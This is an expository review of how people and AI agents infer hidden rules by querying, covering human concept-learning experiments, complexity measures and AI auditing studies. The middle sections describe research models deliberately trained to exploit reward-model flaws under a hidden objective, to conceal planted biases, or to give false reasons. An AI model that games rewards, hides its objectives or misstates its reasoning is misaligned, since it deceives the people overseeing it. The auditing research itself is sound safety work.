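| How the model learns | Average probability of the person's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Weighs every possible rule after each answer | 4.5% |
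| Gradually learns a value for each feature | 11.8% |
| Tests one rule at a time, then switches at random | 16.0% |
| Tests one rule at a time, then switches to one with recently rewarded features | 20.2% |

The model that made full use of every answer fit people's behavior worst, even though there were at most 63 rules to track. People relied most on testing rules one by one when they knew that only one type of feature mattered, which is when there are the fewest rules to test. They still earned about 90% as much reward as a near-optimal program.

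But people can earn points without finding the rule. When only one type of feature mattered and people didn't know this, they more often credited features that had no effect. They also specified more features per icon in games without the hint. Someone who keeps building red circles with waves because they earn many points will never find out that only red matters. An auditor has no reason to prefer queries that produce a good outcome, so these results probably understate how well the same people would query if they only wanted to find the rule.

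### Querying an unknown function

Huang (2020), in *Mystery Functions*, set up something closer to probing a piece of software. Students typed inputs into a web page, saw what a hidden function returned, and could go on for as long as they liked. When they thought they knew the function, they described it in words and predicted its output for three new inputs. Some of the students came from psychology courses at Indiana University and the rest from a software engineering course at Brown University. (The thesis counts 148 participants in one place and 168 in another.)

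One of the functions was a classifier that took a list of whole numbers and returned true if their sum was odd. This is an exclusive or in which an entry counts as "on" if it is odd. A second version returned 1 or 0 instead of true or false. The percentages for correct answers are shares of the answers that described a function at all:

| Function | Indiana: described a function | Indiana: fully correct | Brown: described a function | Brown: fully correct |
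| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of a list | 63% | 73% | 100% | 87% |
| Median of a list | 67% | 15% | 98% | 70% |
| Is the sum odd? (true/false) | 58% | 16% | 100% | 82% |
| Is the sum odd? (1/0) | 53% | 13% | 97% | 83% |

Most of the software students could identify the odd-sum rule from queries they chose themselves, but very few of the psychology students could. Programmers often use odd-or-even tests, so they may have thought of the right kind of rule sooner. One person, also a Brown student, rated all the answers, but the rating is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

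Huang concludes that the true/false version was harder, because more students got it completely wrong. But the two versions were not quite equivalent. For the list −8, 3, whose sum is odd, the accepted quiz answer was "false" in the true/false version and 1 in the other, so a student with the right rule would have failed the true/false quiz.

Huang counted the edits needed to turn each list into the next one to see how students chose their inputs. The most common edit was replacing a single number, and the next most common was adding a number. Students sometimes repeated the same kind of edit several times in a row, which Huang interprets as a sign that they were working methodically. However, the average run of identical edits was only about two inputs long, and although changing one entry at a time is a good way to see what each does, replacing one number also requires the least typing.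 Huang did not calculate how informative the inputs were or compare them with random ones.

### Mastermind: worse than random

Cheyette, Callaway and colleagues (2023), in *People seek easily interpretable information*, did make that comparison, using the code-breaking game Mastermind. In their version, the hidden code has four digits, each from 1 to 4. After every guess, the player learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the code but in the wrong place, but not which digits these are. If the code is 1344 and the guess is 1233, one digit is in the right place (the 1) and one is in the wrong place (a 3). There are 256 possible codes, and each one works like a rule that assigns an answer to every guess.

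In the first experiment, 40 people played ten games each, with up to 15 guesses per game. The researchers excluded nine people who solved fewer than five games. The other 31 solved 83% of their games, averaging 7.6 guesses in the games they solved. A program that always picked the most informative guess averaged 3.8, and one that guessed at random until only one code was possible, and then named it, averaged 4.9.

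People's guesses gave 0.25 bits less information than random ones on average. This was true of each of their first four guesses, so forgetting or repeating guesses late in the game doesn't fully explain it. Guesses that took longer were better, but even those that took more than 30 seconds were no better than random on average.

However, poor guesses account for only a small part of the delay. People had enough information to identify the code after 4.5 guesses, and the random program had enough after about 3.9. The program then named the code on its next guess, while people needed another 3.1. People therefore needed 2.7 more guesses than the program in total, roughly 0.6 because their guesses were less informative and 2.1 because they did not see what the answers implied.

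### The case for easy queries

People can't use the information in an answer if they can't work out what the answer implies. Cheyette and colleagues argue that a less informative query can then be the better choice. To show how, they built a model that plays Mastermind but stores only short logical statements about the code, such as "it contains exactly one 2". When an answer would take a long statement to express, the model stores a shorter one that contains part of the same information. The table compares two opening guesses. Its values for expected information come from counting the answers that all 256 codes would give.

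| First guess | Expected information | Codes ruled out by a perfect reasoner | Codes ruled out with short statements only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1123 | 3.27 bits | 88% | 14% |
| 1111 | 1.76 bits | 67% | 44% |

The answer to 1111 gives the number of 1s in the code. The answer to 1123 could be "one in the right place and two in the wrong place", which fits 40 different codes and is hard to summarize briefly. A player with unlimited reasoning would do much better to guess 1123, but a player who can only keep short statements in mind would do better to guess 1111.

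In a second experiment, people finished games that a program had started. The program opened with either the most informative guesses possible or the most informative guesses whose answers were easy to state. The most informative openings left about 14 possible codes on average, and the easy openings left about 27. Yet the 30 people included in the analysis needed another 6.7 guesses to finish after the most informative openings and only 4.3 after the easy ones. They also finished 35 seconds faster after the easy openings. Because the researchers decided which clues people got, this is good evidence that the easy clues themselves were more useful.

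In the third experiment, 38 people chose between an informative guess and an easy one at each step until the answers had determined the code. They then had to name the code without further feedback. They picked the easy guess about 55% of the time in the first game, which was not significantly different from chance, and about 74% of the time by the tenth. According to the fitted model, people solved about 72% of games in which they had picked only easy guesses and 31% of those in which they had picked only informative ones. The difference in solving rates is weaker evidence, because people chose which type of guess to make and because easy guesses prolonged the guessing phase, which gave people more clues.

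### Telling processing costs from poor planning

The growing preference for easy guesses suggests that people learn what they can use, but it doesn't show that this is why they query badly on their own. Someone with no plan might also drift towards simple-looking guesses, and Cheyette and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether or how people estimate the difficulty of an answer.

The effort of processing answers is also a poor explanation for some of the other results. In the 2-4-6 task, every answer was "yes" or "no", and the students had a written record. Understanding the answer to 1, 2, 3 takes no more effort than understanding the answer to 8, 10, 12, but most students still kept to sets that fitted their rule. The difficulty seems to have been thinking of a query that could show their rule was wrong.

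*Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* (Braunlich and Love, 2021) describes a model in which a learner gathers information until the expected cost of gathering more exceeds the expected benefit. Almost any choice of query looks sensible in such a model if the cost is high enough, so researchers need to measure the cost separately from the choices it is supposed to explain. A learner who weighs costs sensibly can still end up with false beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a few bad early experiences lead the learner to avoid an option permanently, so the learner never discovers that it is better in the long run.

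Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Give players a display that crosses out the impossible codes after each answer. If processing costs are the reason for easy guesses, players should switch to informative ones once the display does the work. Players who plan poorly would have little reason to change.
- Offer two guesses whose answers are equally easy to understand but differ in how much they reveal. A player who is economizing on effort should take the more informative one. Repeating 1111 gives a very easy answer and no information, so someone who repeats it isn't economizing sensibly.
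- Ask people to choose guesses for a computer that will do all the reasoning. If they know what makes a guess informative and avoid such guesses only because the answers are hard to use, they should now choose them.

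## Exercises with trained models: human users, audit teams and language-model agents

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers made up the hidden rule and could check any answer against it. A trained model follows whatever rule its training produced, which is closer to what an auditor faces, but researchers still need to know that rule to score attempts to find it. They can use a model simple enough to read, such as a weighted sum, or train a neural network until it follows a rule they chose beforehand.

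### Adjusting an applicant's profile

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, had 199 online participants work out how an algorithm decides who gets into a master's programme. The algorithm was a linear model that added up fifteen weighted attributes, such as grades and test scores, and sorted applicants into four classes from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

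Some people could change any attribute of an applicant and see the new decision, which amounts to querying the classifier. Others could only browse fixed profiles and their decisions. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the total. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

All participants then took a 12-question quiz. Five questions were about which decision an applicant would get or which of three applicants had the best chance, and four were about which change would help an applicant most. The other three were about the effect of raising an attribute whose name the researchers had hidden, because people could otherwise say that higher grades help without having learned anything about the algorithm. Participants also rated their own understanding. The averages below are sums of the published regression coefficients.

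| What people saw | Correct, out of 12 | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 7 | Minutes spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profiles and chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Being able to change the profiles raised scores by 1.5 to 1.8 questions, and the chart raised them by 0.6 to 0.8. Cheng and colleagues report the first effect as two questions, but their coefficients are consistent only if the regression counted the control group as users of fixed profiles without a chart. The gain from fixed profiles without a chart was 0.55 questions with a standard error of 0.45, which could easily be chance, although they write that all four interfaces raised scores significantly.

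People with adjustable profiles may have benefited partly because they spent over four minutes longer. Everyone chose how long to spend, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the profiles from the effect of the extra time. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people could still use the interface during the quiz. If they could, someone with adjustable profiles might have entered an applicant from a question and read off the decision.

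Although the rule had no interactions, even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong, perhaps partly because the classifier returned only four classes. Changing one attribute alters the class only if the applicant is near a boundary, so without the chart many changes would have seemed to have no effect.

Self-ratings alone would have been misleading. The chart improved quiz scores but left self-rated understanding almost unchanged. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not score significantly better. The quiz tested whether people could predict decisions and knew which attributes mattered, but nobody had to state the rule.

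### Switching concepts on and off

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that detects features people have names for, then computes the class from those features alone. Users can therefore switch a feature on or off and see how the classification changes.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tried this with 705 people in two studies. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they told two species of sparrow apart. Each model determined the class from a weighted sum of six features, which for the emails included time pressure and a request to open an attachment. A user could in principle have tried all 64 combinations of these features.

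People who judged the emails without help were right 76% of the time. Accuracy was 81% for those who saw the model's classification, 83% for those who also saw the detected features, and 83% for those who could switch the features. The differences between the three kinds of help were not significant.

These percentages measure how well people recognized fraud and give little evidence of whether they had learned the model's rule. The researchers picked the emails so that the model classified eight of every ten correctly. Someone who knew its rule and always followed it would have scored 80%, less than the 83% scored by people who saw the detected features. To do better than the model, people had to notice when it was wrong. On the emails it misclassified, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, while those who saw only the classification were right 55% of the time.

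People mostly used the switches to correct features that the model had detected wrongly. This is a sensible way to improve a classification, but it leaves most combinations of features untried, so it is a poor way to explore the rule. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that the models helped only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the features and actively used the switches. The last condition is hard to interpret because people were randomly assigned to have switches but chose whether to use them, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

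Bogani and colleagues also asked people how confident they were and how much they trusted the model. They did not test whether anyone could predict the model's output or state its rule, so their study cannot show whether switching features helps people recover a rule.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Professional auditors may have far more time and skill than these users. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams of researchers investigated a language model that their colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had been trained.

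Reward models are programs that stand in for human raters by scoring a language model's answers. The researchers taught the language model about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited flaws that the training had never rewarded. Its hidden objective was, roughly, to do whatever reward models score highly.

Finding a model's objective is much more open-ended than recovering a classifier's rule, because the input can be any text and there is no list of candidate objectives. The teams had to look for odd behaviour and then find a single cause that explained it.

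Three of the four teams identified the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

Four teams are far too few to establish that queries are not enough. If access made no difference and one of the four was going to fail anyway, the failure would still have fallen on the team with only queries one time in four. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05, and one failure in one attempt rules out hardly anything. The teams also consisted of different people. And because the teams that got the weights also got the training data, we cannot tell from the result how much each mattered.

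Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built AuditBench, a larger test with 56 language models that have planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, which they do not disclose when asked. An automated agent investigated the models with various sets of tools. It did best with tools that only query the model, although tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped. Part of the reason is that a tool can reveal relevant information without the agent reaching a better conclusion. So the failure of the team that could only query its model may not be typical, at least when the auditor is a program.

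### Observing and intervening

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, compared what a language model learns from random examples with what it learns from queries of its own. They mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and gave it three kinds of hidden system:

- programs that take a list of whole numbers and return a number;
- formal languages, such as all strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, where a query reveals whether a given string belongs;
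- an equation from economics that scores baskets of goods, where a query reveals which of two baskets scores higher.

The languages and the equation both act as classifiers with two classes. The equation is

U = (Σ aᵢ xᵢʳ)^(1/r),

where xᵢ is the quantity of good i, aᵢ is its weight, and r sets how far a surplus of one good can make up for a lack of another. Take two goods with weights of 0.5 each, and compare a basket of 3 and 0 with a basket of 1 and 1. If r = 1, the scores are 1.5 and 1, so the first basket wins. If r = 0.5, they are 0.75 and 1, so the second one does. A single well-chosen comparison can therefore separate two values of r.

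When GPT-4o only observed, it received up to 100 random inputs with their outputs and then stated its hypothesis. For programs and languages, another version of GPT-4o scored the stated rule from 0 to 10. For the equation, the researchers measured the error in the estimated values of r and the weights. GPT-4o's performance stopped improving after about ten examples. Bayesian programs, which recalculate the probability of each hypothesis after every example, kept improving, but they are given the class of rules in advance through a set of hypotheses designed for the task.

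When GPT-4o could intervene, it began with ten random examples and then had up to 50 rounds. In each round it could submit an input, check its guess of the output for an input it chose, or stop. In this setting, its performance kept improving on all three kinds of system.

Better data doesn't seem to be the main reason. Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o's queries and their answers to the Bayesian programs, which did not consistently learn more from them than from random examples. A fresh run of GPT-4o given the same queries and answers did worse than the run that had chosen the queries. Similarly, studies of human learning have found that people often benefit less from queries that someone else chose.

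Geng and colleagues take this to mean that making up queries helps the model refine its own hypothesis. But the improvement could also have come from extra reasoning, regardless of who chose the inputs. In the run where the model chose the queries, it also wrote an analysis as it went along, while in the fresh run it received all the data at once and none of that analysis. A better control would give the model the same queries one at a time in a second run and let it write its own analysis after each answer.

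To see what went wrong without queries, people examined 20 of GPT-4o's very poor answers for each kind of system. They classed 17 of the 20 program failures as overcomplication, meaning that GPT-4o had read too much into the data and produced a needlessly complex rule. They classed 16 of the 20 equation failures as overlooking, meaning that it had ignored some of the evidence or settled for a vague conclusion. Of the language failures, 8 were overcomplication, 11 were overlooking and one was neither.

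The language of equal numbers of As and Bs shows how a query can correct either mistake. Suppose the examples so far are AB and AAABBB. Someone who concludes that the rule is "an odd number of As, then the same number of Bs" has overcomplicated it, and can discover this by submitting AABB, which the system accepts. Someone who concludes "As followed by Bs" has overlooked the matching numbers, and can discover this by submitting AAB, which the system rejects.

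GPT-4o's plateau is weak evidence about how newer models would perform. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found nearly all the flaws planted in the clinical models, though that was a different kind of task.

### Decision trees planted in language models

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show a known behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 of them by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to follow random decision trees. In one scenario, the model is given ten fields describing a car, such as its year, brand and price, and answers yes or no to whether one should buy it. The trees had depths of one to four, and a tree of depth d tested exactly d of the ten fields. The test included only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation inputs.

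The agents that tried to recover the trees worked from random inputs instead of choosing their own queries. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule based on ten of these inputs and the model's answers. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs to measure its fidelity. About half of the answers were yes, so guessing would score around 50%.

The table below gives results for models that were not trained to explain their answers. The second column is for a program that samples many decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. The last column is the F1 score for naming the right fields, which is 100% only if the agent's rule mentions exactly the fields in the tree.

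| Tree depth | Agent's fidelity | Voting program's fidelity | Agent's score for naming the fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.4% | 97.3% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 86.6% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 66.2% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 58.2% | 34.0% |

The agent did nearly as well as the program, which knew that the rule was a decision tree, so the low scores for deep trees are mostly due to a lack of information. If all ten fields were on/off and every test split the inputs evenly, there would be 20 possible rules at depth 1, which take at least 5 yes/no answers to tell apart. There would be 110 rules at depth 2 (at least 7 answers), about 7,000 at depth 3 (13) and about 7.5 million at depth 4 (23). The agent had ten answers, and many of the real fields are numbers, which adds more possibilities. No investigator could reliably have identified the deeper trees from these examples.

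Zhong and colleagues also gave the agent the output of tools that look inside the model. Gradient-based methods, which measure how strongly each field affects the answer, raised fidelity by about 3 to 5 points on average, while other tools changed it by about two points at most. At depth 4, the best gradient method raised the score for naming the fields from 34.0% to 56.7%, but it raised fidelity by less than four points. An agent that knows the four fields still has to work out 16 combinations.

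An auditor can also ask a language model for its reasons. Zhong and colleagues trained some models to give the true reason with each answer and others to give a false one that cited irrelevant fields. With true reasons, the agent's average fidelity rose from 73.0% to 81.8%, a larger gain than with any tool for inspecting the model's internals. With false reasons, it fell from 75.0% to 73.1%. Asking for reasons can therefore be very effective, but an auditor needs another way to check the answers.

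### When a deep tree computes a simple rule

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained new versions of 80 of these car-buying models, 20 at each depth, using the same trees but a different method, to find out whether damage from the original training had affected audit results. They also found that depth did not reliably predict how difficult a rule was.

One of their depth-3 trees gives the same answer on both branches of most of its tests, so it reduces to "yes if the car is used". All nine methods they tried recovered it with 100% fidelity. The methods averaged 63% fidelity on another depth-3 tree, whose answer depends on the brand, the number of seats and the price.

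To measure this difference, Wang and colleagues compute each rule's best one-field accuracy. They try every rule that uses a single field, such as "yes if the price is below 40,000", and record how often the best one agrees with the true rule on the 100 test inputs. The result is 100% for the first tree above and 56% for the second.

| Tree depth | Average best one-field accuracy | Rules that one field reproduces, out of 20 | Share expected by chance |
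| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 | 67% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 | 0.02% |

The last column is calculated from how Zhong and colleagues built the trees. They assigned answers to the leaves at random, but required between 40% and 60% of answers to be yes. If every test splits the inputs evenly, a tree of depth 2 has four equally common leaves, and exactly two of them must say yes. There are six ways to choose those two. Four give a rule that depends on one field, and the other two give XOR or its opposite. So most trees of depth 2 are either as easy as a tree of depth 1 or among the hardest rules that two features can form, and the average fidelity of 83.9% at that depth combines both kinds.

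Among trees of the same depth, best one-field accuracy was correlated with how well the agents did. The rank correlation was 0.76 for the agent that saw only ten examples, where 1 would mean that the rules rank in the same order on both measures. For the other methods, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.78.

Some of that correlation is built in, because an agent that finds the best single field and ignores everything else scores close to the best one-field accuracy. The measure therefore predicts how well a crude rule will do, which is different from how easy the true rule is to find. Wang and colleagues also call it an imperfect proxy, since two rules of different complexity can be equally close to a one-field rule. Nor does it replace depth, because its average is almost the same at depths 2 and 3, while the agent's fidelity fell by 19 points between them in the original experiment.

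A rule could also be wrong despite high fidelity. Wang and colleagues ran one agent five times on a tree of depth 3 that tests fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The agent wrote a different rule each time, with fidelities from 47% to 87%. Besides interior and fuel economy, the 87% rule used price, which the tree ignores, and it left out horsepower. On a tree of depth 1, all five runs found the right rule.

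Researchers who ignore these differences in difficulty can misjudge what makes a model easy to audit. Wang and colleagues found that simpler rules were both easier to recover and less damaging to install, so the original models that had kept more of their general ability seemed easier to audit. The same was true for the agent that saw only ten correct examples and never interacted with the model, so the model's ability could not have been the cause. The relationship disappeared once they controlled for best one-field accuracy.

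### Agents that choose their own queries

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients. An agent based on Gemma 4 31B then tried to identify the bias. It started with ten biased answers and could send the model its own prompts for up to 15 turns.

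With black-box access only, the agent stopped after 3.4 turns on average and never used all 15, even though its instructions encouraged it to use most of them. It did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias.

The main reason seems to be how often the models mentioned the bias when explaining an answer. When models with the race bias gave a biased answer, they cited the patient's race in their reasoning 79% of the time. The figure was 44% for the gender bias and 9% for the age bias. Across all 163 models, the rank correlation between this rate and the agent's success was 0.79. A good score on this task may therefore reflect attentive reading more than well-chosen queries. An agent could have tested for the age bias by querying pairs of patients who differed only in age.

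In one set of runs, an agent missed such a test. Wang and colleagues gave it a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. One altered answer mentioned lithium, a drug that did not appear in the case. The agent suspected a bias towards lithium for bipolar disorder and in one run used its entire budget on that idea. It never tested the patient's age in any of the runs with the tool, and all of those runs got the lowest possible score. Without the tool, it had correctly noticed the preference for aggressive treatment. The students in the 2-4-6 task also kept testing the wrong idea, though they had come up with it themselves.

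### People and agents on the same task

Most of these exercises don't compare people with language models. Geng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Bayesian programs, and Zhong and colleagues compared their agents with other automatic methods. The closest comparison is in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which gave an agent the same hidden-objective problem that the four human teams had worked on. The agent solved it in 13% of runs, and it too tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. At 13% per run, at least one of four independent runs would succeed about 43% of the time, but someone would have to recognize the right answer.

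The agent's 13% and the three successes in four human attempts aren't comparable measures of skill, because a whole team made each human attempt, while 13% is the rate for a single agent. The agent also had tools for reading the model's internals and analysing data, so its result doesn't show what it could do with queries alone.

A controlled comparison of people and agents would be fairly easy to set up with the planted trees, because Zhong and colleagues have released their models and evaluation code. People could see the same ten cars and answers as the agent, write a rule and have it scored on the same 90 inputs. A second group of people and agents could choose their own ten cars. For trees of depth 1 or 2, where ten answers can be enough to work out the rule, this would show whether people or agents make better use of a query.

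## Comparing complexity measures with observed difficulty

Decision-tree depth was a poor guide to how hard a car-buying rule was to recover, and best one-field accuracy was an imperfect substitute. Psychologists have been looking for a better measure since the 1960s, mostly using rules over three or four on/off features. They compute a number for each rule and check whether it matches how hard people find the rule. Nearly all their data come from people who were shown examples rather than choosing their own, so a measure that fits those data may not predict difficulty for people who query.

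### The six Shepard concepts

Most of these measures try to explain a result that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961. With three on/off features, 70 rules are positive on exactly four of the eight inputs. If one ignores the names of the features and which value counts as "on", there are only six different kinds:

| Type | The output is positive when |
| --- | --- |
| I | a is off |
| II | a and b are both on or both off |
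| III | c is off and a is off, or c is on and b is off |
| IV | at most one of the three is on |
| V | a is on and so are b and c, or a is off and b and c are not both on |
| VI | an even number of the three are on |

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird recount that in one of the studies, people saw the inputs one at a time, guessed the class of each and gradually learned the concept. In the two later studies, people saw all the inputs together, already labelled, and had to remember the concept and express it as a rule. People made no queries in any of the studies. Type I was the easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally difficult, and finally Type VI. Other researchers have replicated this order many times.

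The number of queries needed cannot explain why Type VI is harder than Type I. Someone who knows only that four of the eight inputs are positive can stop querying once they have found all four positives or all four negatives. This takes at most seven queries, and 6.4 on average if they query in random order. These figures are the same for all six types, so the difference in difficulty has to do with how people interpret the answers.

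### Counting instances, feature mentions and separate cases

The simplest measure is the number of positive instances. The three-switch circuit, whose light is on when (a or c) and not b, has three. The Shepard concepts all have four, so this measure cannot rank them.

Minimal description length is the number of feature mentions in the shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". It is three for the circuit. *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* (Abriola, Tano and colleagues, 2021) also counts each "and" and "or". A formula with m mentions has m − 1 of these, so its length becomes 2m − 1 and the ranking stays the same.

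The mental-model count is the number of cases left after merging positive instances that differ only in an irrelevant feature. The circuit has two. In Type II, the two instances with a and b on differ only in c, so they merge, as do the two with a and b off, which leaves two cases. In Type IV, "none on" can merge with "only a on" to give "b and c off", but "only b on" and "only c on" then have nothing left to merge with, so there are three cases. In Type VI, every pair of positive instances differs in two features, so none can merge and there are four cases.

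| Rule | Positive instances | Feature mentions | Separate cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a or c) and not b | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Type I | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Type II | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Type III | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Type IV | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Type V | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Type VI | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The number of feature mentions and the number of separate cases both rank Type I as the simplest and Type VI as the most complex. But both measures rate Types II and III as equally complex, while Shepard's participants found Type II easier. Both also rate Types III and V differently, although the participants found them about equally hard.

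Jacob Feldman revived description length in 2000, and his version seemed to fit the Shepard order. Several researchers then pointed out that many of his formulas were not the shortest. Grouping instances by one feature can produce such a formula. For Type III, grouping by feature a gives "a is off and b and c are not both on, or a is on, b is off and c is on", a correct formula that mentions features six times. The same grouping also gives six mentions for Types IV and V, which matches their equal difficulty in the Shepard order. The shortest formulas for Types III, IV and V have four, five and six mentions, so they fit that order less well.

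As Goodwin and Johnson-Laird argue, there is also no good reason to limit the formula to "and", "or" and "not". If "exactly one of" is allowed too, Type VI needs only three mentions. It would then count as simpler than Type III, although people find it the hardest of the six types.

### Algebraic complexity, structural invariance and dependence

Feldman proposed a different measure in 2006. Algebraic complexity breaks a rule down into simpler regularities and takes a weighted average of their complexity. Soloviev and Halpern (2020), in *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment*, describe the regularities as if-then statements, which count as more complex the more conditions they have. Type V breaks down into three statements:

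- if a is on, b is on;
- if a is on, c is on;
- if b and c are on, a is on.

Two of these statements have one condition and the third has two. Type I is a single statement with no conditions ("a is off"), and Type VI takes four statements with two conditions each. If each statement scores −0.5 for no conditions, 0 for one and 0.5 for two, the totals match the published values for all six types. The circuit breaks down into "b is off" and "if a is off, c is on", so it scores −0.5, the same as Type I.

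Ronaldo Vigo's measure, from 2009, is based on structural invariance, meaning how often a positive instance stays positive when one feature changes. The following formula reproduces the published values for the six types:

complexity = p / (1 + √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)),

where p is the number of positive instances and sᵢ is the share of them that stay positive when feature i flips. In the circuit, flipping a or c keeps the light on in two of three cases, while flipping b always puts it out. The complexity is therefore 3 / (1 + √(4/9 + 0 + 4/9)), or 1.54.

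Lee and Johnson-Laird gave no formula for dependence, so there are no published values for it. Their criterion for a partly independent circuit is that one position of a single switch settles the output. Among the Shepard concepts, only Type I meets it. Each concept has four positive instances, so if switch a being off were enough to make the output positive, the four instances with a off would be the only positive ones, and the rule would be "a is off". The criterion therefore can't rank the other five concepts.

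Average sensitivity comes closer to a usable number. It is the number of features whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. It doesn't quite measure dependence between features. The rules "a and b" and "a" both score 1, although the effect of a depends on another feature only in "a and b".

| Rule | Algebraic complexity | Structural complexity | Average sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
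| (a or c) and not b | −0.5 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| Type I | −0.5 | 1.66 | 1 |
| Type II | 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Type III | 0 | 2.14 | 1.5 |
| Type IV | 0 | 2.14 | 1.5 |
| Type V | 0.5 | 2.34 | 2 |
| Type VI | 2 | 4.00 | 3 |

Of the three measures, only structural complexity puts Type II between Type I and the middle group. Algebraic complexity ties Type II with Types III and IV, and average sensitivity ranks it as harder than both.

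Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, used sensitivity to track how people's rules changed as they learned. Their 87 participants sorted pictures of eight bees, which differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, and got feedback after each choice. A statistical model then inferred which rule each person seemed to be using at each point. The sensitivity of these rules rose over the 48 rounds, and people learned the bees that fitted a one-feature rule sooner than the exceptions. In these tasks a one-feature rule always did better than chance, but for Types II and VI every one-feature rule is right exactly half the time, so people who start with one have no better-than-chance rule to refine.

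### Learners who find Type II hard

The measures differ most on Type II, and people also differ in how hard they find it. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, review a different order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest: I, IV, III, V, II, VI. They call it the general order because it appears in several settings. Adults show the full order when the features are hard to tell apart by eye, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour. Four rhesus monkeys found Type II harder than Types III to V. Children found it harder than Types III and IV, but were not tested on V or VI.

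According to the same review, even adults who see clearly separate features, such as size and shape, find Type II easier than Types III to V only when the instructions encourage them to look for rules or to attend to particular features. Most people who set out to audit a classifier probably do this anyway.

Pape and colleagues' own measure can produce either order. It adds up how uncertain the class remains once someone knows none, one, two or all three of the features, with uncertainty in bits. For Type II:

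- knowing nothing leaves 1 bit, since half the inputs are positive;
- knowing any one feature still leaves 1 bit;
- knowing a and b leaves 0 bits, but knowing a and c, or b and c, leaves 1 bit;
- knowing all three leaves 0 bits.

A learner who can pick the best pair of features has a total of 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. A learner who can't pick gets the average over the three pairs, 0.67, and a total of 2.67. The best-choice version should suit adults with separate features and the average version everyone else:

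| Type | Best choice of features | Average over choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 1 | 2.00 |
| II | 2 | 2.67 |
| III | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| IV | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| V | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | 3 | 3.00 |

The best-choice column gives the Shepard order and the average column gives the general order. The best-choice version also explains 83% of the variance in people's error rates across the six types in one dataset with separate features, and the average version explains 97% in one with features that are hard to separate. A good fit is not very surprising, though, with only six rules and two versions to choose from.

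### Counting noisy tests

Soloviev and Halpern define a measure for someone who already knows the rule. This person wants to know whether the output is positive for a particular input, but can only test the input's features with an unreliable instrument. In their example, each test is right three times in four. A correct guess about the output earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 16 points, and declining to guess scores 0. Guessing therefore has a positive expected score only if the person is more than 16/17 (about 94.1%) sure. The test complexity of a rule is the smallest number of tests that can make someone that sure.

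If all inputs are equally likely, "a or b" takes two tests. If both tests are of feature a and come out "on", the output is positive with 95% probability. (Testing a and b once each gives at most 93.75%, which isn't enough.) A rule that uses a alone takes three tests, because two give only 90%. This rule comes out harder than "a or b" because "a or b" has a 75% chance of being positive before any tests. An exclusive or takes seven tests, since a mistake about either feature reverses the answer. Soloviev and Halpern prove that no rule over n features has a higher test complexity than the exclusive or of all n.

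They give no values for the Shepard concepts, but the same calculation gives 3, 7, 6, 5, 6 and 11 for Types I to VI. This matches the general order, apart from a tie between III and V. Soloviev and Halpern compared their measure with Shepard's results and reported that the rankings mostly agree, except that people found exclusive ors of two and three features easier than some other rules. That exception is true of the two-feature case, Type II, but not of the three-feature case, Type VI.

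This work is purely theoretical and had no participants. In its tests, the rule is known and the input is hidden, which is the reverse of querying a classifier. Even so, the match with the general order suggests that uncertainty in perceiving the features may be part of what makes Type II hard for children, monkeys and adults looking at colours.

### Feldman's 76 concepts

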